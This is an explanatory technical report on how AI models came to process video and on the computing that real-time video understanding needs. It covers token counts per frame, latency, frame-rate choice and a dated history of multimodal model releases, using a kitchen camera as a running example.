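# From text to live video: how AI models came to process video, and the computing that real-time video understanding needs

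## What video understanding means and how computing is measured

In video understanding, an AI model processes moving images so that it can answer questions about them, describe them or act on them. Most models that do this today are language models, like those behind chatbots, with an added component that converts pictures into a form the language model can process. Some work on finished recordings, while others receive a live feed from a phone, smart glasses, a security camera or a robot.

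Suppose someone wants to mount a camera above a kitchen worktop and connect it to a video model. Before buying hardware or signing a contract, they will want to know how much computing the model needs to follow the camera, how well it will perform, and where cost and ability are heading. They can't answer these questions without first defining "follow the camera". Finding a step of last night's recipe in a recording and stopping a robot arm before it knocks over a pan may need much the same components, but the acceptable delays easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

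### Tokens, parameters and operations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. Images, video and sound become tokens too. A vision encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the words. The number of tokens per picture varies widely between models and largely determines how much computing video needs.

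A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. To process a token, the computer multiplies the token's numbers by the parameters and adds up the results. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion FLOP per token, and a typed question of 100 words, or roughly 150 tokens, needs about 2.4 trillion FLOP.

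FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a speed. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, so a figure given in FLOPs can be ambiguous. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the peak speed of Google's TPU v5e chip as 197 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed the 100-word question would take 12 milliseconds, though it would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach their peak. The estimate also leaves out the calculations between tokens in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. These calculations use no parameters, so the rule of 2 FLOP doesn't count them. They add little work for a short question but a good deal for a long video.

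Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Their layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) covers, the router picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, said in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active. It therefore needs about 74 billion FLOP per token, instead of the 1.4 trillion it would need if it used every parameter. Only the arithmetic is reduced. Memory still has to hold all 700 billion parameters, because the next token may go to other experts. Mixing up the total and active counts would make an estimate of the arithmetic about 19 times too high, or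 an estimate of the memory about 19 times too low.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model produces an answer in two stages, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes in detail. In prefill, the model reads many input tokens at once. In decoding, it writes its output one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. So a reply of 50 tokens takes about 50 passes through the model, and no pass can start before the previous one ends.

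During prefill, the model also computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in each attention layer. The KV cache stores them for attention to use again later. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole sequence for every token of the reply. The cache takes up memory in proportion to the number of tokens it holds, which soon becomes a problem when a camera runs continuously.

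During prefill, the chip fetches a parameter from memory once and applies it to many tokens, so speed usually depends on arithmetic. When decoding for a single user, the chip has to fetch the active parameters and the whole cache for each token it produces. Decoding speed therefore depends on memory speed, and a FLOP count is a poor guide to how quickly the reply appears. Live video involves mostly prefill, because frames keep arriving while replies are short and often absent.

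The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Google defines it as a combined limit on input and output. A recording may fit within the window, but a live camera feed eventually fills any window, and the system then has to discard or condense older material.

### Keeping up and responding in time

A video is a series of still images, called frames, and the frame rate is the number of frames per second. Cameras often record 30 frames per second, while models often sample only one. At that rate, a glass can fall from a worktop to the floor between two samples, since the fall takes less than half a second. The model may still receive a frame showing the broken glass, but more computing can't recover the frames of the fall that it never received.

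Throughput is the amount of video, or the number of tokens, that a system processes per second across all its users. Latency is the delay between an event or question and the response. A system can have high throughput and still respond slowly. For example, a service might collect the kitchen video in one-minute clips and process each clip in ten seconds. Its throughput is six times what one camera requires, so one machine could handle six kitchens. But if milk boils over five seconds into a clip, the service waits 55 seconds for the clip to end and takes ten more to process it, so the alert comes 65 seconds after the spill.

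The same trade-off exists on a much smaller scale inside the computers that run the models. Operators group requests from many users into a batch, so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. How To Scale Your Model calculates the theoretical best case for a language model of 13 billion parameters, with a reduced KV cache, on eight TPU v5e chips. With a single user, each token takes 4.2 milliseconds and the system produces 240 tokens per second. With 64 users in the batch, it produces 3,757 per second, but each user waits 17 milliseconds per token, so a 50-token reply takes 0.85 seconds instead of 0.21. A figure given only as "tokens per second" can mean either the total for all users or the speed that one user gets, a distinction Erdil explains for his own charts.

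Requests also wait for a place in a batch. Pope compared this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds. A request that just misses one waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next, and the journey takes another 20. The delay starts before a request reaches the model. For robots, *PhyAI* (2026) divides the total delay into five parts: capturing the image, transferring it, queueing, running the model, and handing the result to the controller. A faster model directly shortens only the time spent running the model. The same breakdown applies to a spoken warning, with a loudspeaker in place of the controller.

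A "real-time" system must therefore keep up with the stream and respond within a deadline. *StreamingEval* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It uses MaxFPS, the highest frame rate a system can sustain without a lasting backlog, for the first, and time to first token, the interval between the arrival of a question and the start of the reply, for the second.

A system that processes frames even slightly slower than they arrive falls further behind for as long as the camera runs. If the kitchen system receives two frames per second and can process only 1.8, it is 120 frames behind after ten minutes, and the newest frame will be 67 seconds old by the time the system has processed it. Skipping frames prevents the backlog but lowers the true sampling rate below the nominal one. The service with the one-minute clips could keep up with incoming video for years, but its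 results would still arrive too late to be useful in a kitchen.

### Four jobs for one camera

How strict the two conditions are depends on the job. Product descriptions and research papers alike use "video understanding" for at least four.

| Job | In the kitchen | Video the model can use | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a recording | "When did I add the salt?", the next day | The complete file, in any order | The question |
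| Questions during a live stream | "Is the back burner still on?" | Everything up to the question | The question |
| Unprompted responses | "Tell me when the milk starts to rise" | Everything so far, as it arrives | The event |
| Control of a machine | A robot arm stirs the sauce | Recent frames and the arm's position | Any change in the scene |

**Answering questions about a recording** is called offline video understanding. Standard tests give the model the complete file and, as *LiveStarPro* (2026) notes, set no real-time limit on latency. No new frames arrive while the model works, so the only time limit is how long the user will wait. The system can go back over a passage at a higher frame rate and use later events to interpret earlier ones. For example, the pan a cook scrubs at the end of a video is probably the one that burned earlier. For offline work, throughput matters mainly because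 it determines the cost.

**Questions during a live stream.** In streaming video understanding, a model must answer without seeing future frames and within a deadline. The test rules in *StreamDLM* (2026) accordingly allow a model only the video up to the moment of the question. No single deadline suits every question, since a cook whose pan is on fire needs an answer sooner than one looking for a spoon.

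Many tests of real-time video understanding check only whether a model answers correctly without seeing later frames. Tang and colleagues describe a "pseudo-streaming" set-up in which the tester cuts the video at the time of the question and then lets the model process the clip like any finished file. This stops the model from using the future, but no frames pile up while it works, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can keep up with live video.

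Researchers also disagree about what "real-time" means. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for full-duplex models, which keep taking in frames while they reply. The streaming systems it describes stop taking in frames during a reply, so any correction comes late by up to the length of that reply. If an answer about the burner lasts four seconds and the milk boils over during the first, the system cannot respond to the milk until the answer ends. This delay hardly matters for one-word answers but matters a lot for running commentary, so a buyer should ask which sense of "real-time" a supplier means.

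**Unprompted responses.** *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (Chatterjee, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between retrospective and proactive questions. "Did I turn off the gas?" is retrospective because it asks about the past. "Remind me to turn off the gas when I take the pan off" is proactive because it concerns a future event whose timing is unknown. The paper also includes cases in which nobody has asked for anything, such as a blind person unknowingly reaching toward a live stove. To respond proactively, a system has to keep processing the video and repeatedly decide whether to respond or stay silent, even though silence is correct for most of a day in a kitchen.

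Chatterjee and colleagues measured how exact the timing must be by asking people to mark the interval in which a response would be acceptable. The tolerance was 2.5 seconds either way for answering a question once the evidence appears, 1.5 seconds for guiding someone through a procedure, one second for correcting a mistake in a known procedure, and half a second for an unrequested warning. These figures come from eight annotations per task and reflect when viewers thought a response was well timed. The limit for a warning that must come before a hand touches the stove may well be tighter.

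Faster hardware reduces only part of the delay. Wang and colleagues separate system-level delay, the time the computation takes, from decision-level delay, the time between the end of an event and the model's choice to respond. A system that can start a sentence in 0.2 seconds may still produce its alert three seconds after the milk boils. The checking schedule also adds delay. *StreamDLM* checks once per second of video whether to respond, so up to a second can pass between an event and the next check. That wait alone can exceed a tolerance of half a second.

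**Control of a machine.** A model that controls a machine has to meet a deadline many times a second. A robot arm that runs at 30 steps per second, for example, needs a command every 33 milliseconds. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes this rate as typical for tasks with a lot of physical contact. If the model takes longer, the arm either stalls or acts on an out-of-date picture, because the real world, unlike a simulator, can't be paused while the model computes. When the system falls behind, it does better to drop old frames than to queue them, since they are of little use to a moving arm.

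Developers often get around the 33-millisecond limit by having the model produce a short series of future commands at once, so the arm moves smoothly while the model prepares the next series. People can easily mistake this smooth movement for quick reaction, and *vla.simd* (2026) cautions that the rate at which a system supplies actions does not measure how often it takes in new information. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out that when calculation and movement overlap, the reaction time ranges from the model's delay to that delay plus the interval between two calculations, depending on when the event occurs.

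Suppose the model needs 200 milliseconds per calculation and the system starts a new calculation every 500 milliseconds, the time in which 15 commands are sent. The motors then receive 30 commands per second without a gap. If a child's hand appears over the pan, the arm responds after 200 milliseconds if a calculation is just about to start, or after 700 if one has just started. The average is 450 milliseconds. Halving the model's delay at the same interval would reduce the average to 350 milliseconds. Keeping the slower model but starting a calculation every 200 milliseconds would reduce it to 300, but would require two and a half times as much computing.

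## Dating the steps from text to images, video and live streams

The four jobs became possible at different times. Flamingo, a model from the AI company DeepMind, answered questions about short clips in 2022, while ChatGPT subscribers could first show it a live camera feed in December 2024. DeepMind never released Flamingo, so someone fitting out a kitchen in 2022 could not have used it, even though it is true that AI has understood video since that year. Each date depends on which event counts as arrival, and writers on AI use at least five different ones.

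### Five dates for one capability

A paper shows that researchers got something to work under the conditions they describe, often on short clips and with no time limit. A demonstration shows it working at least once, in a scene that the developer chose. A limited release lets some outsiders try it, such as paying subscribers or people in certain countries. Release through a programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send input to the model. The API release date matters most to anyone who wants to build a kitchen system. The start of wide use is the hardest of the five dates to establish, because companies seldom publish how many people use a particular feature.

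The gaps between these dates can be long. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it showed the model answering questions about pictures, but gave only one partner access to that ability, an app for blind people called Be My Eyes. ChatGPT subscribers got it from late September and developers in November, so sources could date image input in GPT-4 eight months apart. Other gaps are short. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's latest large model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, reported its general release on 13 October.

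Reference pages can also give misleading dates. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of technical summaries, shows when each summary was last updated, not when the model was released. It gives 27 August 2026 for Gemini Omni Flash, which Google launched three months earlier, in May.

### From captions to hour-long recordings

Early large language models, including GPT-3 (2020), read and wrote only text. ChatGPT was also limited to text when it opened to the public in November 2022, although laboratories had already built language models that could process images.

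OpenAI published an important part of that work, CLIP, in January 2021. Its researchers trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for a picture and its own caption closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart. CLIP could then sort pictures into categories it had never been trained to recognise by checking which of several descriptions fitted best, but it couldn't write a description itself. The main change was in the training material. Earlier image classifiers needed people to label pictures by hand, while CLIP used captions that were already on the internet in huge numbers.

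In April 2022, DeepMind presented Flamingo, a model that could write about what was in a picture. DeepMind took a trained language model of 70 billion parameters and a trained vision encoder, left both unchanged, and trained new layers to connect them. One new component condensed the encoder's output to 64 tokens, whether the input was one picture or several frames of a clip. Other new layers let the language model use those tokens as it wrote. A prompt could now mix text, pictures and short videos.

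GPT-4 brought image input to a general assistant in 2023. A user could photograph the contents of a fridge and ask what to cook. OpenAI has not published how the model processes images, so outsiders can't say which design change made this possible, but open models from the same year give some idea of how it might work. In LLaVA, from April 2023, a small learned layer converts the output of CLIP's image network into the form the language model uses for words. Its developers then trained the combined model on sample conversations about images.

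Long videos were the next obstacle because they contain so many images. According to Prompt Engineering Guide's *Gemini 1.5 Pro*, the largest context window available before February 2024 was 200,000 tokens. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised that to 1 million, enough for about an hour of video. A user could now submit a whole cookery programme and ask when the salt was added. Google attributed the longer window to changes throughout the model but described few of them.

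Gemini 2.5 extended this in 2025. Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić (2025), in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, reported that the model found 16 separate product presentations in a ten-minute section of a conference talk and counted 17 times that a person used a phone in another video. Google chose both examples. The post also introduced a low-resolution setting, which uses fewer tokens per frame and fits about six hours of video into a window of 2 million tokens. But Google's developer guide, *Gemini models*, listed a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro that summer, enough for about three hours of video at the same setting.

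### Live camera input, dated five ways

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant, the next day. In both demonstrations, people pointed a phone camera at things and talked with the model about them. Astra's tester asked where she had left her glasses, and the assistant answered correctly using footage from earlier in her walk around the office.

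OpenAI and Google described different design changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the first version of ChatGPT's voice feature used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote an answer, and the third read it aloud. GPT-4o handled sound within a single model. OpenAI put the average wait for a spoken reply at 0.32 seconds, down from 5.4 seconds for the three-model sequence with GPT-4. Google said that Astra encoded video frames continuously, combined them with speech into a timeline of events, and stored the timeline for quick recall.

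| Kind of date | Event | Date | Time since first demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | GPT-4o, then Project Astra | 13 and 14 May 2024 | – |
| Paper | VideoLLM-online, a research model for streaming video | June 2024 | 1 month |
| Programming interface | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepts streamed sound and video | 11 December 2024 | 7 months |
| Limited release | Live video for ChatGPT Team, Plus and Pro users | 12 December 2024 | 7 months |
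| Wide use (nearest available date) | Camera sharing in Google's Gemini app becomes free on Android and iPhone | 20 May 2025 | 12 months |

The paper came after the demonstrations, from a separate group of researchers in Singapore and at Meta. In December, the first programming interface opened a day before the first release to subscribers. Simon Willison recorded both events as they happened in the blog post *OpenAI*. He introduced his chickens to ChatGPT by name over live video, and it identified each of them later in the conversation.

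The date also depended on where people lived and which plan they had. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real-time video analysis rivaling Gemini 2* reported that business and university customers would have to wait until January, and that people in the EU and four other European countries couldn't use the voice mode that contained the feature.

Developers using OpenAI's interface had to wait longer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) announced image input for live voice conversations on 28 August 2025. This covered only still images, and the model's documentation, OpenAI's *gpt-realtime*, lists video as unsupported. A company that saw the GPT-4o demonstration and planned a kitchen product around OpenAI's interface could send sound and still images, but not video, 15 months later. It could have streamed video to Google's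 model after seven months.

The last date in the table marks when anyone could use the feature without paying, which is only a stand-in for when many people began using it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. The figure doesn't show how many of them ever turned the camera on.

### Generating video from any input

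On 19 May 2026 Google launched Gemini Omni, a family of models that generate and edit video. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes a model that can "create anything from any input", starting with video output. A user can upload a clip, ask for a different background, and then ask for further changes. Earlier video generators tended to fail to keep characters and scenes consistent over several rounds of editing, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026).

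The design change is only partly public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes a transformer, the standard design for language models, with built-in support for text, picture, video and sound inputs. The Next Web noted at the launch that Google had not explained how the design relates to Veo 3, its earlier video generator.

Subscribers got Omni Flash on the day of the announcement. According to Google's log of interface changes, developers got a preview on 30 June and the general release on 27 August, 100 days after the announcement. Omni also accepted fewer kinds of input than "any input" suggests. At launch the only sound it accepted was a voice reference, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists sound as unsupported. Omni belongs in a history of video models because it has to process a clip to edit it, but it was built to generate ten-second videos and is of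 little use to someone who needs a warning about boiling milk.

### GPT-Live and full-duplex models

GPT-4o's voice mode took turns with the user. It waited for a silence before replying and could mistake a short pause for the end of a question. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in its app on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it keeps processing sound while it speaks. OpenAI says that it decides many times per second whether to talk, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It also passes difficult questions to a larger model, at first GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while that model works. OpenAI released it to developers on 10 September with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

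GPT-Live takes sound but not video. OpenAI said at launch that video and screen sharing would follow "soon". OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-Live 1*, lists images and video as unsupported. The ChatGPT app accepts attached pictures, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the updated GPT-Live-1.1 still doesn't support video or screen sharing. An unofficial directory, LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI*, dates that update to October 2026 and recommends the family for "vision and multimodal work", which could lead buyers to choose the wrong model.

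OpenAI's help pages direct eligible subscribers who want live video to the older Advanced mode. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing GPT‑Live* that the voice mode GPT-Live replaced used a model from the GPT-4o era. A ChatGPT subscriber who uses live video in late 2026 therefore probably gets an older model than one who only talks.

Full-duplex speech is also older than GPT-Live. The French laboratory Kyutai demonstrated a full-duplex speech model called Moshi in July 2024, two years before OpenAI offered full-duplex speech to ChatGPT's users. Full-duplex video has so far appeared mainly in research models such as MOSS-Video-Preview. The section "Making a model respond at the right moment" covers the interaction model from the company Thinking Machines.

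### What current models accept

Suppliers mean one of two things when they say a model accepts video. With native video input, the developer sends a file or a stream, and the model's own software selects frames, keeps track of time and usually processes the sound. With extracted frames, the developer's program cuts the video into still pictures and sends those. The program also has to add the times as text and handle the sound separately. Without the sound, the model would miss a smoke alarm that goes off outside the picture.

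A model with native video input may still receive only some of the frames. In most of the tests that Baddepudi and colleagues published, Gemini 2.5 received one frame per second, up to a maximum of 256 frames. For an hour-long recording, that limit means one frame every 14 seconds. A supplier should be able to state the frame rate in either case.

| Model | Inputs | How video reaches it |
|---|---|---|
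| Gemini 3 Pro | Text, images, sound, video, PDF | As a complete file; no live connection |
| GPT-6 Astra | Text, images | As frames that the developer extracts |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | Text, images, video as frames | Up to 60 seconds at one frame per second |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | Text, sound, video | Live |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, streaming preview | Text, images, sound, video | Live |
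| gpt-realtime | Text, sound, images | As single pictures during a conversation |
| GPT-Live-1 | Text, sound | Not at all |

The first row comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* and is the nearest guide to its successor, Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Rao (2026) describes Argon building simulations from robot camera feeds and from first-person footage filmed by people. Argon can therefore work from video in some form, but Rao's examples don't show whether it received whole files or selected frames.

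OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists sound and video as unsupported, so a service that advertises video analysis with this model must be extracting frames. That may be good enough for finding a step in a recipe video. An input list applies only to the version it names, so a buyer would need to check GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, separately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also needs its own check. The Claude models of 2025 took text and images but not video, so it is safer to assume that a service using Fable 5.2 extracts frames until Anthropic's documentation for that version shows otherwise.

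Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, vary widely in how long a video they can handle. The 60-second limit for Gemma 4 comes from NVIDIA, which hosts the model. That would cover only a small part of a recipe. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, released in January 2025, could already handle recordings of more than an hour. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026, has to be checked separately, because the text and coding tests on which it ranks highly don't measure how well it handles video.

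The strongest models and the live ones are mostly different products. According to Google's documentation, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro supports a live connection. Google's current model list describes the small, older Gemini 2.5 Flash Live as a model for "voice and video agents", but the newer Gemini 3.8 Live only as one for voice. These one-line descriptions don't list every input, so they don't prove that 3.8 Live can't take video. In July 2026, Google released a preview for robots that takes live sound and video and answers in text. Because the results of a company's best model may not carry over to its live model, the live model's own results are a better starting point for estimating how well a live system will perform.

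### Whether the steps are coming faster

Readers may want to know whether the steps came faster over time. The table measures the gaps between them twice, using the dates when each result was first shown publicly and the dates when ordinary customers or developers could first use it.

| Step | First shown | Open to customers or developers | Months since previous showing | Months since previous opening |
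|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures matched to captions (CLIP) | January 2021 | January 2021 | – | – |
| Text about pictures and clips (Flamingo) | April 2022 | Never | 16 | – |
| Pictures in a general assistant (GPT-4) | March 2023 | September 2023 | 11 | 33 |
| Hour-long recordings (Gemini 1.5) | February 2024 | April 2024 | 11 | 6 |
| Live camera (GPT-4o, Astra) | May 2024 | December 2024 | 3 | 8 |
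| Video from mixed inputs (Gemini Omni) | May 2026 | May 2026 | 24 | 17 |
| Full-duplex speech in a mass product (GPT-Live) | July 2026 | July 2026 | 2 | 2 |

The apparent pace of progress depends on which models are counted. If each step is dated by when it was first shown, the first three gaps average 12.4 months and the last three average 9.6, so progress appears to speed up. But Gemini Omni mainly generates video, and a reader could fairly leave it out of a list about understanding video. Without it, the later gaps average 14.4 months, and progress appears to slow down. Dating full-duplex speech from Moshi instead of GPT-Live would move that step to July 2024 and leave a 22-month gap before the next one.

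Even the original list is poor evidence that the gaps are getting shorter. If the six gaps came in random order, the last three would be shorter on average than the first three half the time. The steps also differ in size, and whoever makes such a list chooses them after learning which ones mattered.

A single quantity measured repeatedly would be better evidence than a list of milestones. One candidate is the length of video that fits into one prompt, which grew from about one hour with Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 to about six hours with Gemini 2.5 in May 2025. A factor of two came from assuming a larger context window, and a factor of three came from using fewer tokens per second of video. Two measurements give an average growth rate, but showing whether that rate is rising would take at least three, all using the same resolution and the same kind of release date.

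## Counting the tokens in a video stream

Any estimate of the processing and memory needed for a live camera starts with the number of tokens in each second of video. This is the frame rate multiplied by the number of tokens per frame, which a buyer can work out if the developer has published how the model divides up a picture.

### From pixels to tokens

To process a 448×448-pixel frame from the kitchen camera with Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the software first cuts the frame into patches of 16×16 pixels. This gives 28 rows of 28 patches, or 784 in total, each with 768 colour values.

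The patches then go through the vision encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the encoder uses attention to relate the patches to one another, so its output for each patch also reflects the rest of the picture. The encoder can therefore give a plain grey patch different numbers depending on whether it is part of a pan handle or the worktop. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which covers a sister model with the same encoder, says the encoder has about 543 million parameters. The encoder produces one list of numbers per patch, so there are still 784 lists.

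A small two-layer network then merges each block of 2×2 neighbouring patches into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). This leaves 196 tokens, each covering 32×32 pixels. The same network also does the projection, giving each token as many numbers as the language model uses for a piece of a word (4,096 in the version with 8 billion parameters).

The language model receives all tokens in one long row, so each token needs information about where it came from. Qwen3-VL marks every visual token with a position in time, height and width, and puts a text label such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames. The previous version, Qwen2.5-VL, encoded clock time in the position numbers instead. In long videos those numbers became very large and widely spaced, and the model needed training examples at many frame rates to learn them. Text labels avoid both problems but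 use some extra tokens.

### Models without a large vision encoder

Some models omit the encoder. An early example, Fuyu, fed image patches into the language model through a single linear projection, as *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified is similar, and merges patches in blocks of 3×3, so each token covers 48×48 pixels. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares an adapted version of this design with an encoder of 27 layers and roughly 400 million parameters. The adapted version passes raw pixels through one linear layer, with normalisation before and after.

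Removing the encoder saves its computation but doesn't change the token count, which depends on the area each token covers. A 480×480-pixel frame becomes 225 tokens if each covers 32×32 pixels, or 100 if each covers 48×48.

Without an encoder, the language model has to learn how the parts of a picture fit together. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) found that access to the image improved accuracy at reading digits from documents by 27.5 percentage points with a pretrained encoder, but by only 1.7 to 3.4 points without one. These were research training runs, and the paper also found that encoder-free models at production scale do acquire information about layout. Someone who wants a model to read an oven display should still test an encoder-free one on that task. The section "Making a model respond at the right moment" covers an encoder-free live interaction model.

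### The token formula and Gemini's rates

Once the number of tokens per frame is known, the rate for a stream follows from a short formula:

**tokens per second = frames per second × tokens per frame + audio tokens per second**

According to Google, Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default. Each frame uses 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at high resolution, and sound adds 32 tokens per second. The formula gives 1 × 66 + 32 = 98 tokens per second at low resolution and 1 × 258 + 32 = 290 at high resolution. Google rounds these to about 100 and 300, partly because timestamps and other metadata add a few more tokens. At low resolution, sound makes up about a third of the total.

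These rates are approximate. Google's *Media resolution*, which covers Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, lists 70 or 280 tokens per frame and 25 per second for sound, for a total of 95 or 305 tokens per second. Actual use can be higher than either set of rates. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports that a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high resolution, or about 106 and 311 per second. At those rates, a window of 1,048,576 tokens holds about two and three-quarter hours of video at low resolution and 56 minutes at high resolution, compared with the three hours and one hour given in Google's guide. An estimate should therefore include a margin of 10 to 15 per cent.

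The error can be much larger when a developer extracts frames and sends them as separate images. By default, Gemini 3 and 4 use up to 1,120 tokens for an image but only 70 for a video frame. At one frame per second, an hour of video would take up to about 4 million tokens as images, instead of 252,000 as video. The developer can lower the image setting, but even the lowest uses 280 tokens per image.

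The formula also assumes that the model receives the whole video at a fixed frame rate. Some recent Gemini models can instead select which parts of a recording to load. This option belongs with the methods in "Choosing a way to reduce the processing".

### How NVIDIA's system gets 98 tokens per frame

NVIDIA's *RT-VLM Performance* describes a system that processes live camera feeds in ten-second chunks. Each chunk contains 80 frames of 448×448 pixels and produces 7,840 vision tokens. At 8 frames per second and 98 tokens per frame, each feed produces 784 tokens per second.

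The Qwen3-VL steps above gave 196 tokens for a frame of this size, twice NVIDIA's figure. The difference comes from merging across time. The system uses a model called Cosmos3 Nano Reasoner, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) explains that the Nano version adapts the Qwen3-VL design with 8 billion parameters. In Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL*, the documentation for running these models, the default settings are a patch size of 16, a merge size of 2 and a "temporal patch size" of 2. The last setting means that each patch takes in the same square of two consecutive frames. The calculation is then:

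1. 448 ÷ 16 = 28, and 28 × 28 = 784 patches for each pair of frames.
2. 784 ÷ 4 = 196 tokens per pair after merging in blocks of 2×2.
3. 196 ÷ 2 = 98 tokens per frame.
4. 40 pairs × 196 = 7,840 tokens per ten-second chunk.

NVIDIA doesn't publish this derivation, but the settings reproduce its total exactly. By coincidence, 784 is both the number of patches per pair of frames and the number of tokens per second, and 98 is both NVIDIA's token count per frame and Gemini's token count per second at low resolution with sound. NVIDIA's figure covers vision only. If the model also processed sound from the camera at Qwen3-Omni's rate of one token per 80 milliseconds, the total would rise by 12.5 to about 797 tokens per second.

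Sending frames as separate images loses the token savings from merging them in pairs. *TimeLens* (2025) sent frames this way to Qwen2.5-VL, which also merges frames in pairs, and had to pair each frame with a copy of itself. In NVIDIA's set-up, the same method would use 196 tokens per frame instead of 98.

### One hour of video

The next table applies Gemini's published rates, including sound, to one hour of video. It assumes the number of tokens per frame stays the same at higher frame rates.

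| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Share of a 1-million-token window | Time to fill the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 98 | 352,800 | 35% | 2 h 50 min |
| 1 | 258 | 290 | 1,044,000 | 104% | 57 min |
| 8 | 66 | 560 | 2,016,000 | 202% | 30 min |
| 8 | 258 | 2,096 | 7,545,600 | 755% | 8 min |
| 30 | 66 | 2,012 | 7,243,200 | 724% | 8 min |
| 30 | 258 | 7,772 | 27,979,200 | 2,798% | 2 min |

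Only the setting in the first row leaves room in the context window for a question and an answer after an hour of video. At high resolution and an ordinary camera's full frame rate, the window fills within minutes. NVIDIA's rate of 784 tokens per second comes to 2.8 million tokens per hour.

Many models have much smaller context windows. *POINTS-Long*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, puts 64 frames of 480p video at about 20,000 tokens. At that rate, a 32,000-token window holds only about 50 seconds of video sampled at two frames per second.

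NVIDIA's system processes each ten-second chunk in a separate call, so it never comes near a limit of a million tokens. But if the cook asks about something that happened 20 minutes ago, the frames are no longer in the context, and the system has to answer from captions or other notes it saved.

### Choosing the frame rate

The shortest event that matters sets the minimum frame rate. If an event lasts *d* seconds and the model needs at least *n* frames of it, the system must sample at least *n* ÷ *d* frames per second. One frame may be enough to show that a pan is on the floor, but showing which way it fell takes at least two. Repeated movements are harder to capture. At one frame per second, a whisk that circles a bowl exactly once per second is in the same place in every frame and appears not to move.

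Suppose the cook drops a pinch of salt into the soup, and the hand is over the pot from 12.2 to 12.8 seconds into the recording. At one frame per second, the system samples at 12 and 13 seconds, and both frames show the hand beside the pot. The salt dissolves, so later frames don't show it either. If the cook asks "Did I add the salt?", a model of any size can only guess. With a random starting time, sampling at this rate has a 60 per cent chance of catching a 0.6-second event.

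At two frames per second, only one frame, at 12.5 seconds, shows the hand over the pot, and it could also show the cook checking the heat. At eight frames per second, five frames show the movement. If three frames are enough to recognise it, the formula gives 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 frames per second, which raises Gemini's low-resolution rate from 98 tokens per second at one frame per second to 362.

Events this short are common in tests of fast action. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events for *Moment-Video* and timed the events behind 300 of them. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 88 per cent lasted a second or less. Reviewers then checked the frames that several models had received, which clearly showed 42 to 44 per cent of the events at one frame per second and 90 to 97 per cent at eight.

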